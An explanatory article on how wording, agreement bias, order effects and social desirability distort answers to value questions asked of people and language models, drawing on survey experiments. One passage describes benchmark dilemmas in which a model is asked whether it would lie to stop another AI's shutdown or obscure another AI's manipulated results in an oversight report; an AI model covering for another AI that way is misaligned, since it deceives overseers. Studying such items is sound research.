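# Wording bias in value questions written by language models: evidence, audit and correction

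## What value questions are and how people answer them

A value question is meant to reveal what a person or a language model considers important, right or preferable. Value questions, such as "Should a doctor tell a dying patient the truth?", differ from factual questions, such as "Did you see a doctor this year?" Pollsters and social scientists have long asked people value questions, and researchers now ask models too. The collected answers form a value dataset, which researchers can use to describe a population or to evaluate or train a model.

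People's answers depend partly on a question's wording and its position in the survey. Survey researchers have closely studied four such influences. Agreement bias, also called acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with a statement or say yes regardless of its content. Leading wording pushes answers one way through a presupposition, a loaded term, a one-sided reason or an implied right answer. An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the questions or answer options. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

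### How a language model comes to write the questions

Sometimes the model writes a fixed questionnaire in advance, so every respondent reads the same words. *AI for Survey Design* tried this with five models on topics such as work, living conditions and national politics. A poster on the work, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*, reports that the models produced 900 items, 612 of them valid. We will use an invented item of this type as a running example: "Do you agree that AI systems should always respect people's autonomy?" It is a poor question, but a hurried editor would probably let it through because it is grammatical, short and on topic.

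A model can also write questions during an interview, in response to what the person has just said. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had its model Claude interview 80,508 people. Claude asked everyone a set list of questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. When someone talked about getting more work done, it asked what that would make possible for them, and some people turned out to want more time with their families. In an earlier, smaller study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, then predicted their verdicts on new scenarios. Such follow-ups suit the individual, but two people in the same study may end up answering different questions.

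The respondent may also be another model. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with 1,040 bare yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each question into ten detailed dilemmas, then kept a random 3,000. In one, the model under test learns that another AI has manipulated its results while developing treatments that help terminal patients. The model is asked whether it would obscure the truth in its oversight report "to protect the ongoing medical research that could potentially save lives". That last clause gives a reason to hide the deception, while the phrase "obscure the truth" weighs against hiding it.

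Researchers sometimes slant test items on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write requests that set two values against each other, and then write variants that favoured one of the two. They wanted to represent users with strong preconceptions, whose requests are harder to answer well. This produced over 410,000 scenarios. Slanted wording is useful in that kind of test, but harmful when the researcher takes the question to be neutral.

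### Four steps to an answer

The standard account of how people answer questions comes from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and his colleagues. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four steps: the respondent understands the question, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and reports an answer. The wording and order of questions can interfere with each step.

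Understanding a question means working out what it is about. When the wording leaves that unclear, people look for clues in the context. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. When the question came just after a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Some respondents had evidently taken it for an anti-inflation measure. In a repeat of the experiment with another unfamiliar issue, wording that explained the issue removed the effect. Autonomy is a familiar word, but the preceding questions may also affect how people interpret it. One respondent may think of privacy and another of the right to ignore a chatbot's advice. Leading wording also affects understanding, because a presupposition fixes what is at issue before the respondent starts thinking about it.

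People recall only a sample of their beliefs about a subject, and the beliefs that come to mind most easily are over-represented. In another of the experiments, support for legal abortion was higher after four questions on women's rights, scattered among unrelated items, than after questions on traditional values. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that this effect should occur only in people with mixed views, because committed supporters think of women's rights anyway and committed opponents have no such belief to recall. A one-sided reason inside a question can have the same effect as an earlier question, and more directly.

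When people make a judgment, they weigh what has come to mind against some standard, which an earlier question can supply. During the Cold War, Americans were much more willing to admit Communist reporters if they had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that answering the first question brought to mind a norm of reciprocity, which people then applied to the second.

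To report a judgement, the respondent fits it to the options on offer and may then edit it to agree with earlier answers or to look respectable. Social desirability bias arises mainly at this stage. Agreement bias can also arise here, when "yes" is the easiest answer to give, though it may start earlier if a statement brings to mind mainly the reasons in its favour.

| Bias | Step where it mainly enters | In the autonomy question |
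|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | Recalling, judging and reporting | "Do you agree that" offers one side and asks for assent |
| Leading wording | Understanding and recalling; reporting, if it implies a right answer | "Respect" is a word of praise, and no competing value appears |
| Order effects | All four | Earlier items on privacy or on suicide prevention could change what "autonomy" calls to mind |
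| Social desirability bias | Reporting | "No" can sound like contempt for other people's freedom |

The scheme is more useful for classifying possible errors than for finding the cause of one that has already occurred. People with a settled view may skip most of the steps and report a judgment they already hold. The steps can also be hard to distinguish. In one set of experiments, viewers who had watched more news about energy gave President Carter overall ratings that more closely matched their ratings of his energy policy. They may have recalled energy more often or given it more weight, but their ratings don't show which.

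### Settling for an acceptable answer

All this takes effort, and respondents have little reason to make it, so they may satisfice, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Herbert Simon in 1956. In the milder form, respondents go through the steps carelessly, recalling a little and weighing it roughly, while in the stronger form they skip recall and judgement and look for an answer that will seem acceptable.

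People who satisfice take the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, side with the status quo, give every item on a list the same rating, or answer "don't know". Satisficing is one reason why agreement bias occurs and why the order of answer options matters, rather than a fifth bias alongside the other four. Answering "yes" to the autonomy question is an example of satisficing, because it requires no thought about what an AI system should do when a person's choice endangers someone else.

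Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, grants that the satisficing model accounts for motivation, which the four steps neglect. Designers can work on the conditions that encourage respondents to take shortcuts, which include hard questions, long questionnaires and subjects they care little about. Follow-up questions written by a model risk encouraging shortcuts too. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) found that personalised questions within a survey increased engagement, but cautions that they can lengthen the survey and overwhelm people.

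The habit can affect more than averages. *Satisficing*, a methodological report of the General Social Survey, concludes that it can dramatically distort what researchers infer from correlations. For example, if the same tired respondents say yes to a statement about autonomy and to one about obedience, the two values will seem correlated.

### Why value questions are exposed

People can recall how many children they have, but they may never have considered the autonomy of AI users before being asked about it. Even on political questions, many people change their answers when asked again. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) looked at Americans who answered the same questions about relations with Russia and government services in January and June 1980. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance alone. These results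 cast doubt on the assumption that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can uncover. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter on values that shift easily, calls this assumption "an article of faith" among researchers.

Political scientists disagree about what this instability means. Philip Converse thought that many people have no real opinion and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. His critics replied that people do have stable "true attitudes", which vague questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman reject both views. They argue that most people have conflicting considerations and answer based on whichever are on their minds at the moment. They cite a man who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought the rich mostly undeserving but was also angry at "welfare cheats".

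A good enough question will measure a person's true attitude if one exists beneath the noise in their answers. But if people form their answers when asked, the question helps shape them, and no wording is wholly neutral. The instability figures come from policy questions, and a person's regard for honesty may well be steadier than their view of government services. But most value questions about AI apply an old value to a new case, which people have to judge on the spot.

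A researcher can check a respondent's claim to have voted against the electoral roll, but no record shows how much a person values autonomy. Behaviour is a partial substitute at best. Chiu and colleagues asked two language models to choose between pairs of values, then compared the results with the models' choices in dilemmas. For both models, privacy ranked fourteenth of sixteen values in the direct questions and first in the dilemmas. The comparison does not establish which ranking, if either, is the true one.

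### Systematic shift and random error

A simple equation keeps the different kinds of error apart:

observed answer = true position + systematic shift + random error

The systematic shift, such as the effect of a leading phrase, moves answers in one direction. Random error moves them up or down by chance and averages out to zero. If people improvise their answers, "true position" can still mean the average answer a person would give if asked many times in a fair way.

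Suppose a survey measures support for autonomy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the population's true average is 60. The wording adds 8 points to everyone's answer. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, partly because people differ and partly by chance. The average of a random sample of *n* people will fall around 68, with a standard error of 25/√*n*.

| People asked | Systematic shift | Standard error | Where about 95% of sample averages fall |
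|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 5 | 58 to 78 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.5 | 63 to 73 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 0.5 | 67 to 69 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.25 | 67.5 to 68.5 |

With 25 people, the range is wide enough to include the true value despite the shift. With 2,500 people, the range is too narrow to include it, so the survey reports a wrong number with a small margin of error. A sample the size of Anthropic's would reduce that margin to about 0.2 points but leave the full 8-point shift. Models make it easier to ask more people and to write more questions. Asking more people doesn't reduce the shift, and adding questions reduces it only if their faults differ enough to cancel out.

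If half of a sample reads one wording and half reads another, the gap between their average answers estimates the difference between the shifts that the two wordings cause. Without a record to check the answers against, researchers can't tell from this gap how far either wording moves answers from the truth.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of a questionnaire often fail to distinguish three claims that need separate evidence: that a question has a suspect feature, that the feature changes answers, and that the change in answers alters a conclusion.

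A reader can spot suspect wording, such as the autonomy question's request for agreement and its use of "always". Finding out whether that wording changes answers takes an experiment, and experimental results on such effects are mixed. Tourangeau and Rasinski report that some well-known context effects did not replicate. Some effects even went in an unexpected direction. For example, a block of questions about the government's duty to provide hospitals and roads lowered support for welfare spending, when a reviewer reading only the text could easily have predicted an increase.

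Answers can also change a good deal without changing the conclusion drawn from them. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of twenty language models while varying such things as the role a model played and the topic of the scenario. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order, so the scores were adequate for comparing models but not for quoting on their own.

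Anthropic's interviews show how hard it is to tell whether a suspect feature of the questions, such as their order, biased the answers. Anthropic asked about hopes before fears, and concedes that this may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between the two. It argues that the order cannot explain everything, because the link between a given hope and the matching fear was much stronger on some subjects than on others. That is reasonable, but an order effect could also vary by subject. Asking a random half of the people about their fears first would be a more direct test.

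In the numerical example, the 8-point shift doesn't change the conclusion that average support is above the midpoint of the scale, since 60 and 68 are both above it. But if last year's survey used a neutral wording and found 62, the new survey would show a six-point rise even though true support had fallen by two points.

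## Agreement bias and leading wording in human surveys

The 8-point shift in that example is imaginary, but real surveys have produced larger ones. In a well-known split-sample experiment, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser randomly assigned each American respondent one of two opposite statements about crime. Statement A was that "individuals are more to blame than social conditions" for crime and lawlessness in the country. Statement B swapped individuals and social conditions.

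If the wording made no difference, the share agreeing with A would equal the share disagreeing with B, because both answers blame individuals. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that 59.6% agreed with A but 43.2% disagreed with B. Most Americans therefore appeared to blame either individuals or society, depending on which statement the survey used.

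### Estimating how many people agree with anything

A simple model turns such a pair of results into an estimate of agreement bias. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with whatever they hear and that the rest answer by content. Among the rest, a share *p* accept the statement. The other group of respondents gets a reversed item, which asserts the opposite, so that agreeing with it means rejecting the original. Then:

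agreement with the statement = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

agreement with its reversal = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

Adding the two lines cancels *p* and leaves 1 + *a*, so *a* is the amount by which the two percentages together exceed 100%.

On the crime item, 43.2% disagreed with B, so 56.8% agreed with it if the figures exclude people who said "don't know". The two agreement figures add to 116.4%, so *a* is 16.4%. The 43.2% who disagreed with B must all have answered by content, and they blamed individuals. Content answerers make up 83.6% of the sample, so about 52% of them (43.2/83.6) blamed individuals. On this estimate, opinion was almost evenly divided, and both majorities came from the wording.

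The value of *a* depends on how "don't know" answers are counted. If 5% of the second group had said "don't know" and the percentages included them, agreement with B would be 51.8% and *a* would fall to 11.4%. The number of such answers depends heavily on the question. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that 6.8% of respondents said they didn't know when the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked in 1974 whether courts were too harsh on criminals. The figure was 29.0% when the question mentioned that people might not have enough information to say, though the balance of opinion among everyone else hardly changed. Anyone applying the formula to published percentages therefore needs to know which answers they exclude.

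The effect for the crime item seems larger than usual. Across ten studies of paired statements, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement and 42% disagreed with its opposite, which puts *a* at 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also gives 10% as the usual size of the effect. In its own tests, models, unlike people, leaned towards "no" in English.

The same value of *a* does more damage to some questions than to others. It adds *a*(1 − *p*) to measured agreement, so it inflates unpopular statements most. With *a* at 16.4%, the model gives these results:

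| Share who really accept the statement | Share who say they agree | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.8% | 14.8 |
| 25% | 37.3% | 12.3 |
| 50% | 58.2% | 8.2 |
| 75% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 91.6% | 1.6 |

Most people probably accept that AI systems should respect autonomy, so agreement bias may barely change the total for that question. But the same bias could more than double the apparent support for a statement such as "An AI system should obey its owner even when this harms other people".

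The model is crude. It ignores people who say no to everything. If their share is *d*, the sum is 1 + *a* − *d*, so the formula gives only the surplus of habitual agreement over habitual disagreement. A respondent who blames individuals and society equally ought to reject both crime statements, which also lowers the sum and hides some of the bias. People who answer at random don't affect the sum, but they pull the estimate of *p* towards one half. The model also divides people into two types, but many probably agree out of habit on subjects they have never thought about and answer by content on the rest. A value of *a* estimated from a crime question may therefore not hold for a question about AI.

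A survey with 500 people answering each wording could also easily miss a bias of 5%, because the 95% margin of error on *a* would be about 6 points either way.

### A check against a forced choice

A forced-choice question names both sides and asks the respondent to pick one, so there is no assertion to agree with. If the model is right, a forced-choice version of the crime question should show about 52% blaming individuals. Schuman and Presser ran one, but Kalton and Schuman's summary gives no percentages for it. Another of their experiments, in the General Social Survey, allows a comparison with a forced choice. Half the sample heard the statement "Most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women" and agreed or disagreed. The other half chose whether men were better suited, women were better suited, or both were equally suited. The survey ran the experiment in 1974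 and 1982, with about 700 people answering each version each time.

| Year | Men better suited, agree/disagree | Men better suited, forced choice | Gap in points | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 47.0% | 33.1% | 13.9 | 21% |
| 1982 | 37.7% | 24.4% | 13.3 | 18% |

The last column gives the value of *a* found by solving the first equation with the forced-choice figure as *p*. The results are close to the estimate from the crime item, but they are probably too high, because the two versions differ in more than format. The forced choice offers the answer that men and women are equal, and some people may have chosen it only because it was mentioned. Kalton and Schuman note that in other experiments, adding a token "or oppose" to a question generally made little difference, while spelling out a real alternative often made a large one. Some of the gap may therefore come from giving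 people more to consider, which is a benefit of the forced choice, rather than from agreement bias.

### Why people agree, and which people

One explanation for agreement bias is that people treat a survey somewhat like a conversation, in which contradicting the other person is rude. Some sociologists put more weight on status and argue that respondents defer to a researcher they see as an authority. If so, people of lower status should agree more often. Some studies have found this, but several others have not.

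Another explanation is satisficing, since agreeing takes less effort than thinking. In one kind of experiment, researchers showed people no questions and told them to guess which answers an experimenter had in mind, with "agree" and "disagree" as the options. People guessed "agree" much more often. Since there was no statement to persuade them, at least some agreement must come from habit or courtesy.

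Even a respondent who thinks about the statement may lean towards agreeing with it, because people tend to look first for reasons why a claim could be true. Questionnaire writers mostly offer plausible claims, so respondents usually find such a reason, and tired ones stop there. For example, people can easily think of a case in which someone ought to have respected another person's wishes, but they take longer to think of one in which doing so would have been a disaster. This confirmatory thinking can lead even a fairly attentive person to accept either of two opposite statements, depending on which one the interviewer reads out.

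A study of family income suggests that people trying to save effort don't always say yes. Telephone interviewers asked whether income was above a series of amounts. When they started at $5,000 and went up until the respondent said no, 37.5% of families were recorded at $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and went down until the respondent said yes, the figure was 63.7%. Agreement bias can't explain the difference, because someone who always said yes would be placed in the top bracket both times. It seems more likely that people gave whichever answer ended the series, though they may also have taken the first amount as a hint about what was normal.

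Education is the characteristic that researchers have most often linked to agreement bias. The gap between the two versions of the politics question was widest among people with the least schooling:

| Years of schooling | 1974: agree/disagree | 1974: forced choice | 1982: agree/disagree | 1982: forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 56.6% | 33.3% | 54.5% | 32.7% |
| 12 | 44.5% | 37.5% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
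| 13 or more | 38.7% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 19.9% |

In 1974 the agree/disagree version showed an association between education and a more favourable view of women in politics, but the forced-choice version showed no statistically reliable link. Schuman and Scott caution that the difference between the formats was of borderline significance in 1974 and weaker still in later telephone surveys, though it reached the conventional threshold in 1982. Even so, the result suggests that question format can affect comparisons between groups with different levels of schooling.

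Agreement bias also varies by culture. Six experiments in a 1997 survey of 1,986 adults in Kazakhstan found agreement bias in the sample as a whole, but more among ethnic Kazakhs than among ethnic Russians. The cultural pattern may depend on the type of question. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz measures values by describing a person and asking respondents how similar they are to that person. *Response styles and self-construals* found that, with this method, agreement bias was strongest among people who saw themselves as self-reliant but also connected to others. The paper concludes that both kinds of question produce their own response habits, and that comparisons need to allow for them.

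Interviewers can encourage agreement as well. Conrad et al., in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, studied interviews that test how people understand a survey question. Asking people directly whether they had a particular interpretation in mind encouraged them to say yes, especially if they were young or had less education. People who were not asked these direct questions volunteered alternative interpretations over four times as often. An AI interviewer that offers its own reading of an answer may also encourage people to agree with it.

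### Inflated political beliefs

Surveys of conspiracy theories and political misinformation often ask whether a false claim is true. Few people believe most such claims, so they fall near the top of the table of inflated percentages, where agreement bias distorts results the most. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2022) randomly assigned survey respondents in the United States and China to a positive or negative version of each question. For some conspiracy theories, agreement bias raised the estimated number of believers by more than 50%. Under the simple model, if 20% of people hold a belief, an *a* of 12.5% raises the reported figure to 30%, a 50% increase.

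The negative version is also biased. If it states that the conspiracy theory is false, people who agree with anything will count as sceptics, and the survey will find too few believers. The two versions are more informative together because their errors are in opposite directions.

Hill and Roberts also found that the wording mattered most to younger people and to those who were very liberal or very conservative. A survey that used only positive versions would therefore exaggerate how credulous people at the political extremes are. The breakdown by group needs more caution than the average effect, because Hill and Roberts (2025) reported in a correction that they had not noticed that the survey company coded missing education as −3105 for 14 respondents. A few such values can dominate an estimate of how agreement varies with education.

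A later reply, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traces a puzzling relationship in the data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents in the original panel, and finds that attention checks alone do not fully fix this. Somebody who clicks "true" on every item to collect a payment looks like a person with a strong tendency to agree. If such respondents also invent their age or politics, they can make a group appear prone to agreement bias when its real members are not. The sum of the two percentages can't distinguish inattentive or fraudulent answers from a real tendency to agree.

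### Forms of leading wording

Unlike agreement bias, leading wording can also distort answers to forced-choice questions. The table gives an invented example of each form, with a less leading question on the same subject.

| Form | Leading question | Less leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "How should companies stop AI systems from eroding people's autonomy?" | "Do AI systems give people more control over their lives, less control, or about the same?" |
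| Loaded term | "Should an AI system meddle when someone decides to stop taking medication?" | "If someone decides to stop taking medication, should an AI system advise against it or leave the matter alone?" |
| One-sided reason | "Should an AI system tell patients their prognosis, so that they can plan the time they have left?" | "Should an AI system tell patients their prognosis straight away, or wait until they ask?" |
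| Implied right answer | "Wouldn't you agree that adults should make their own medical decisions?" | "Who should have the final say over an adult's treatment: the patient, the doctor, or both together?" |

A presupposition is hard to resist because respondents have to accept it to answer the question. Someone who thinks AI systems have no effect on people's autonomy can say so only by refusing to answer the first question.

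In 1941, Donald Rugg ran the classic test of a loaded term, comparing "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" with the same question using "forbid". Saying no to "allow" should mean the same as saying yes to "forbid". According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, far more people said no to allowing the speeches than said yes to forbidding them. Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the "implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Agreement bias would have produced the opposite result, because it adds to the yeses for "forbid" and reduces the noes for "allow", so the dislike of forbidding must have outweighed any agreement bias. Schuman and Presser later ran similar experiments on national samples. For some questions where they changed the tone of a word, the effect varied with education, so the choice of word could alter a researcher's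 conclusions about who held which view.

The General Social Survey asks some people whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asks others the same about "assistance to the poor". Support for spending is much higher with the second phrase. The two phrases differ in meaning as well as tone, though the result is usually cited as proof that a loaded word can change answers. "Welfare" calls to mind particular government programmes and the people thought to abuse them, while "assistance to the poor" could include a soup kitchen. A person could consistently favour one and oppose the other, and the experiment alone can't show how many people do.

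The effect of a one-sided reason may depend on its position in the question. In conversation, speakers tend to give the background first and the main point last, and respondents who expect a questionnaire to do the same give more weight to information near the end of a question. In the prognosis example, the reason for telling patients comes last, where it is likely to have the most influence.

A question can imply a right answer by appealing to experts, the majority or common decency. Braun points out that the phrase "wouldn't you agree" is also ambiguous, because it isn't always clear whether "yes" signals agreement. An analyst may therefore miscount some answers even if the phrase persuades nobody.

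Answer options can also lead respondents. Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job. Given a list of five options, 59.1% chose important work that "gives a feeling of accomplishment", and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When people answered in their own words, 21.3% gave answers that fitted the closest category to the first option, stimulating work, and 1.8% mentioned promotion. Nearly 60% gave answers that weren't on the list, such as pleasant work or good conditions. After the researchers drew up a better list from these answers, smaller gaps in coverage and differences in the results remained. The open answers weren't necessarily the true ones, since people may forget to mention something that matters to them. Their indirect evidence suggested that a well-made list sometimes classified people more accurately.

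### Why a reversed item may not be an exact opposite

The formula for *a* works only if a person who answers by content must accept exactly one of the two statements. Many pairs that look like opposites don't meet this condition. For example, most people would presumably reject "AI systems should never respect people's autonomy", and many would also reject "AI systems should always respect people's autonomy". If 60% agreed with the "always" statement and 5% with the "never" statement, the formula would give *a* = −35%, even though many people in the sample might agree out of habit.

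The strict opposite of "always" is "not always", but "AI systems should not always respect people's autonomy" is clumsy. Some people will overlook the "not", and those who notice it have to disagree with a negative statement to express a positive view. A writer might avoid this by asking about "AI systems that sometimes override a person's choice". This wording is a logical opposite, but "override" is a harsher word than "respect", so the comparison becomes a version of Rugg's experiment. A difference between the two results could come from a habit of agreeing, from the tone of the words or from both.

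The reverse problem arises when people can sincerely accept both statements. This happens easily with proverbs and other vague generalities, because each is true of some situation. The psychologist Douglas Jackson reversed every item in a well-known scale of authoritarian attitudes, which contained many such truisms. People who agreed with the originals tended to agree with the reversals as well, and Jackson saw this as evidence of agreement bias. That bias may explain some of the result, but a respondent can also consistently think that children need both discipline and freedom.

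This problem is especially common with values, because few people hold one value and entirely reject its rival. Someone who agrees that an AI system should respect a user's choices may also agree that it should protect the user from harm. A researcher who treated these statements as opposites would mistake an ordinary conflict of values for careless answering. The crime item is better than most because the words "more to blame than" rule out sincere agreement with both sides, though respondents can still reject both.

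### Should researchers give up agree/disagree questions?

The usual remedy for agreement bias is to replace "agree" and "disagree" with answer options that fit the question. Instead of asking people whether they agree that "my overall health is excellent", a survey can ask how good their health is and offer options from "excellent" to "poor". This removes the assertion that people might simply accept. It also makes the answers clearer, because someone who disagrees that their health is excellent could mean that it is very good or that it is terrible. A question about autonomy might ask, "When a person makes a choice that an AI system considers harmful to that person, how often should the system go along with it?", with options from "always" to "never".

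*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) presents more than five decades of research on agreement bias as a reason to consider replacing agree/disagree options with question-specific ones. Another argument for the change is that it saves effort. To say how far they agree that their health is excellent, people have to decide how good it is and then convert that judgement into a degree of agreement. Question-specific options remove the second step, which should leave people less reason to take a shortcut.

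One reason to keep the agree/disagree format is that the statements are easy to write, and an interviewer can explain the scale once and then read out twenty of them. Inflated totals do not prove that the answers are worthless. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* treats the inflation of agreement as established, but its effect on criterion validity, meaning how well the answers relate to other things they ought to relate to, as less clear. A researcher can still tell who is more populist or more sexist if everyone's score rises by a similar amount. But if some groups agree out of habit more than others, as the results on schooling suggest, the ranking is distorted too.

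New wording doesn't automatically improve measurement either. The American National Election Study, a major survey of US voters, has adopted question-specific options as a remedy. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) compares the two formats on reliability, or how consistently they measure, and validity. These are the right tests because a format could be free of agreement bias and still do badly on both, for example if its options are vague or leave out what people want to say, as the first list of job preferences did.

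Researchers also have reason to keep an old format when they are tracking trends. Between 1974 and 1982, the share of Americans who considered men better suited to politics fell by 9.3 points on the agree/disagree version and by 8.7 on the forced choice. Either format, used throughout, would have shown about the same change. Switching from one to the other in between would have shown a fall of 22.6 points, more than half of it due to the switch. Schuman and Scott warn that other wording effects may not stay so constant over time.

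For a new value question with no earlier results to match, these arguments favour question-specific options or a forced choice between two defensible positions. The convenience of agree/disagree items matters less when a model can draft options in seconds, although someone still has to check that the options cover what people think. Agree/disagree remains reasonable when the researcher is studying the statement itself, such as a proposed rule that an AI company wants the public to accept or reject. A random half of the respondents should then get a carefully written reversal, so that the researcher can at least see how much the answers depend on which version they saw.

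## Order effects and social desirability in human surveys

A question with fair wording can still get different answers depending on what comes before it. The best-known case is the pair of questions mentioned earlier, which asked whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and whether a Communist country should admit American ones. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the first results in 1950. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) reports that 36% of people would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, and 73% when it came second.

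Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment about thirty years later. The percentages below come from the counts in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. His table seems to swap the labels for the two orders, so the columns here follow his text, which agrees with the 1950 result.

| | Communist question first (174 people) | American question first (170 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would admit Communist reporters | 57% | 76% |
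| Would let American reporters into a Communist country | 66% | 83% |
| Gave the same answer to both | 90% | 88% |

The last row helps to explain the other two. Whichever question came first, about nine people in ten gave the same answer for both countries. This fits the norm of reciprocity described earlier, which seems to have worked in both directions. Many who were asked first about Communist reporters said no, and then also said no to access for their own side's reporters.

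A survey about AI could easily ask both "Should an AI system warn a user when the company's instructions work against the user?" and "Should an AI system warn the company when a user's instructions work against the company?" Respondents would probably try to treat the user and the company alike, so their first answer would influence their second.

### Contrast and considerations

An earlier question can also push answers apart, which survey researchers call a contrast effect. When Gallup asked Americans about two leading Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Gingrich did 8 points worse when the question about him came second, while Dole did 4 points better when his came second, according to figures in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017). Respondents apparently judged the second man by comparison with the first.

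Consistency and contrast effects are often hard to tell apart. The Journalist's Resource describes a study in which people were less likely to support affirmative action for women after answering a question about affirmative action for racial minorities. The case for women may have seemed weaker by comparison, or people who had just opposed one programme may have felt obliged to oppose the other.

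In the third route, described earlier, a question brings beliefs to mind, and its effect depends on what people believe. In one of Smith's examples, some respondents answered questions about feeling alienated from society before saying how much confidence they had in major companies. Among people who agreed that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, asking the alienation questions first cut the share with "a great deal" of confidence from 22.6% to 11.9%. The share hardly changed among people who disagreed.

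The effect is larger when people are divided more finely by their alienation answers. Confidence fell by 22.9 points in the middle group and rose by 11.5 among the least alienated, though that rise is based on only 108 people. If these opposite changes are real, the overall shift understates how many answers the order changed. In eight of the ten experiments that Smith examined, the effect occurred wholly or partly among people who had answered the earlier question in a particular way.

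### A general question after a specific one

Writers of value questions often follow a broad principle with a particular case, or the reverse. Schuman and Presser tested whether the order matters with two questions on legal abortion. The general one asked about a woman who wants no more children, and the specific one about a likely defect in the unborn child. In Smith's counts, 61% supported abortion in the general case when that question came first, but 48% did when it came second. Support in the specific case barely changed with the order (83% and 84%).

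Schuman and Presser explained this as subtraction. People who have just approved of abortion for birth defects set that reason aside and answer the general question about whatever reasons remain. If so, the order should affect only people who approved in the specific case. But Smith found similar drops among those who approved (13.1 points) and those who did not (12.8 points). He suggests that the specific question may instead change how people understand the general one. After being asked about birth defects, they would realise that the general question covers no special circumstances, just a wish for fewer children.

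However, the evidence against subtraction is thin. Among people who opposed abortion for birth defects, 10 out of 52 supported abortion on the general question when it came first, compared with 3 out of 47 when it came second. Chance could nearly account for this difference.

Redefinition would be a serious problem for the autonomy question. After an item about a suicidal user, people might take "Should AI systems respect people's autonomy?" to be only about everyday choices, and support could rise. But they might also still be thinking of the suicidal user, which could lower support. Results from other pairs of general and specific questions don't settle which to expect. In the General Social Survey, asking people about their marriages first raised the share who called themselves very happy overall, mostly among the happily married. Schuman and Presser had found a different result in a similar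 experiment.

Separating related questions with unrelated ones sometimes reduces order effects. The General Social Survey included two pessimistic statements about society, that the average person's lot is getting worse and that it is hardly fair to have a child. Among people who agreed with the first, 50.9% agreed with the second when it followed directly, and 31.6% when the survey separated them. But the women's-rights questions mentioned earlier changed support for abortion even though unrelated items came between the two topics.

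### The order of the answers

The order of the options within a question matters too. In 1984 the General Social Survey showed people a card listing thirteen qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. Two-thirds of respondents saw the standard order and the rest saw the reverse. These are four of the qualities whose position changed most:

| Quality | Position in the standard order | Chosen, standard order | Chosen, reversed order |
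|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Each quality was more popular when it was near the top of the list. Good manners ranked fifth in one version and eleventh in the other, so a report on what Americans want for their children would have depended on the order of the list. Honesty ranked first in both. People were not assigned to the two versions fully at random, and those who saw the standard order had more education. Since the effect was larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, this imbalance probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

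The order had less effect on the pattern behind the answers. In both versions, the choices reflected the same contrast between obedience and independent judgment. That contrast seemed more strongly linked to income in the reversed version, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

People who read a list start at the top and often stop at the first option that seems good enough. Listeners can't do this, because the second option interrupts their thoughts about the first. They have the most time to think about the last option, so they tend to choose it more often. *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-reports, adds that extra attention helps an option only if the option brings supporting thoughts to mind. Extra attention to an option that people find absurd should make them less likely to choose it.

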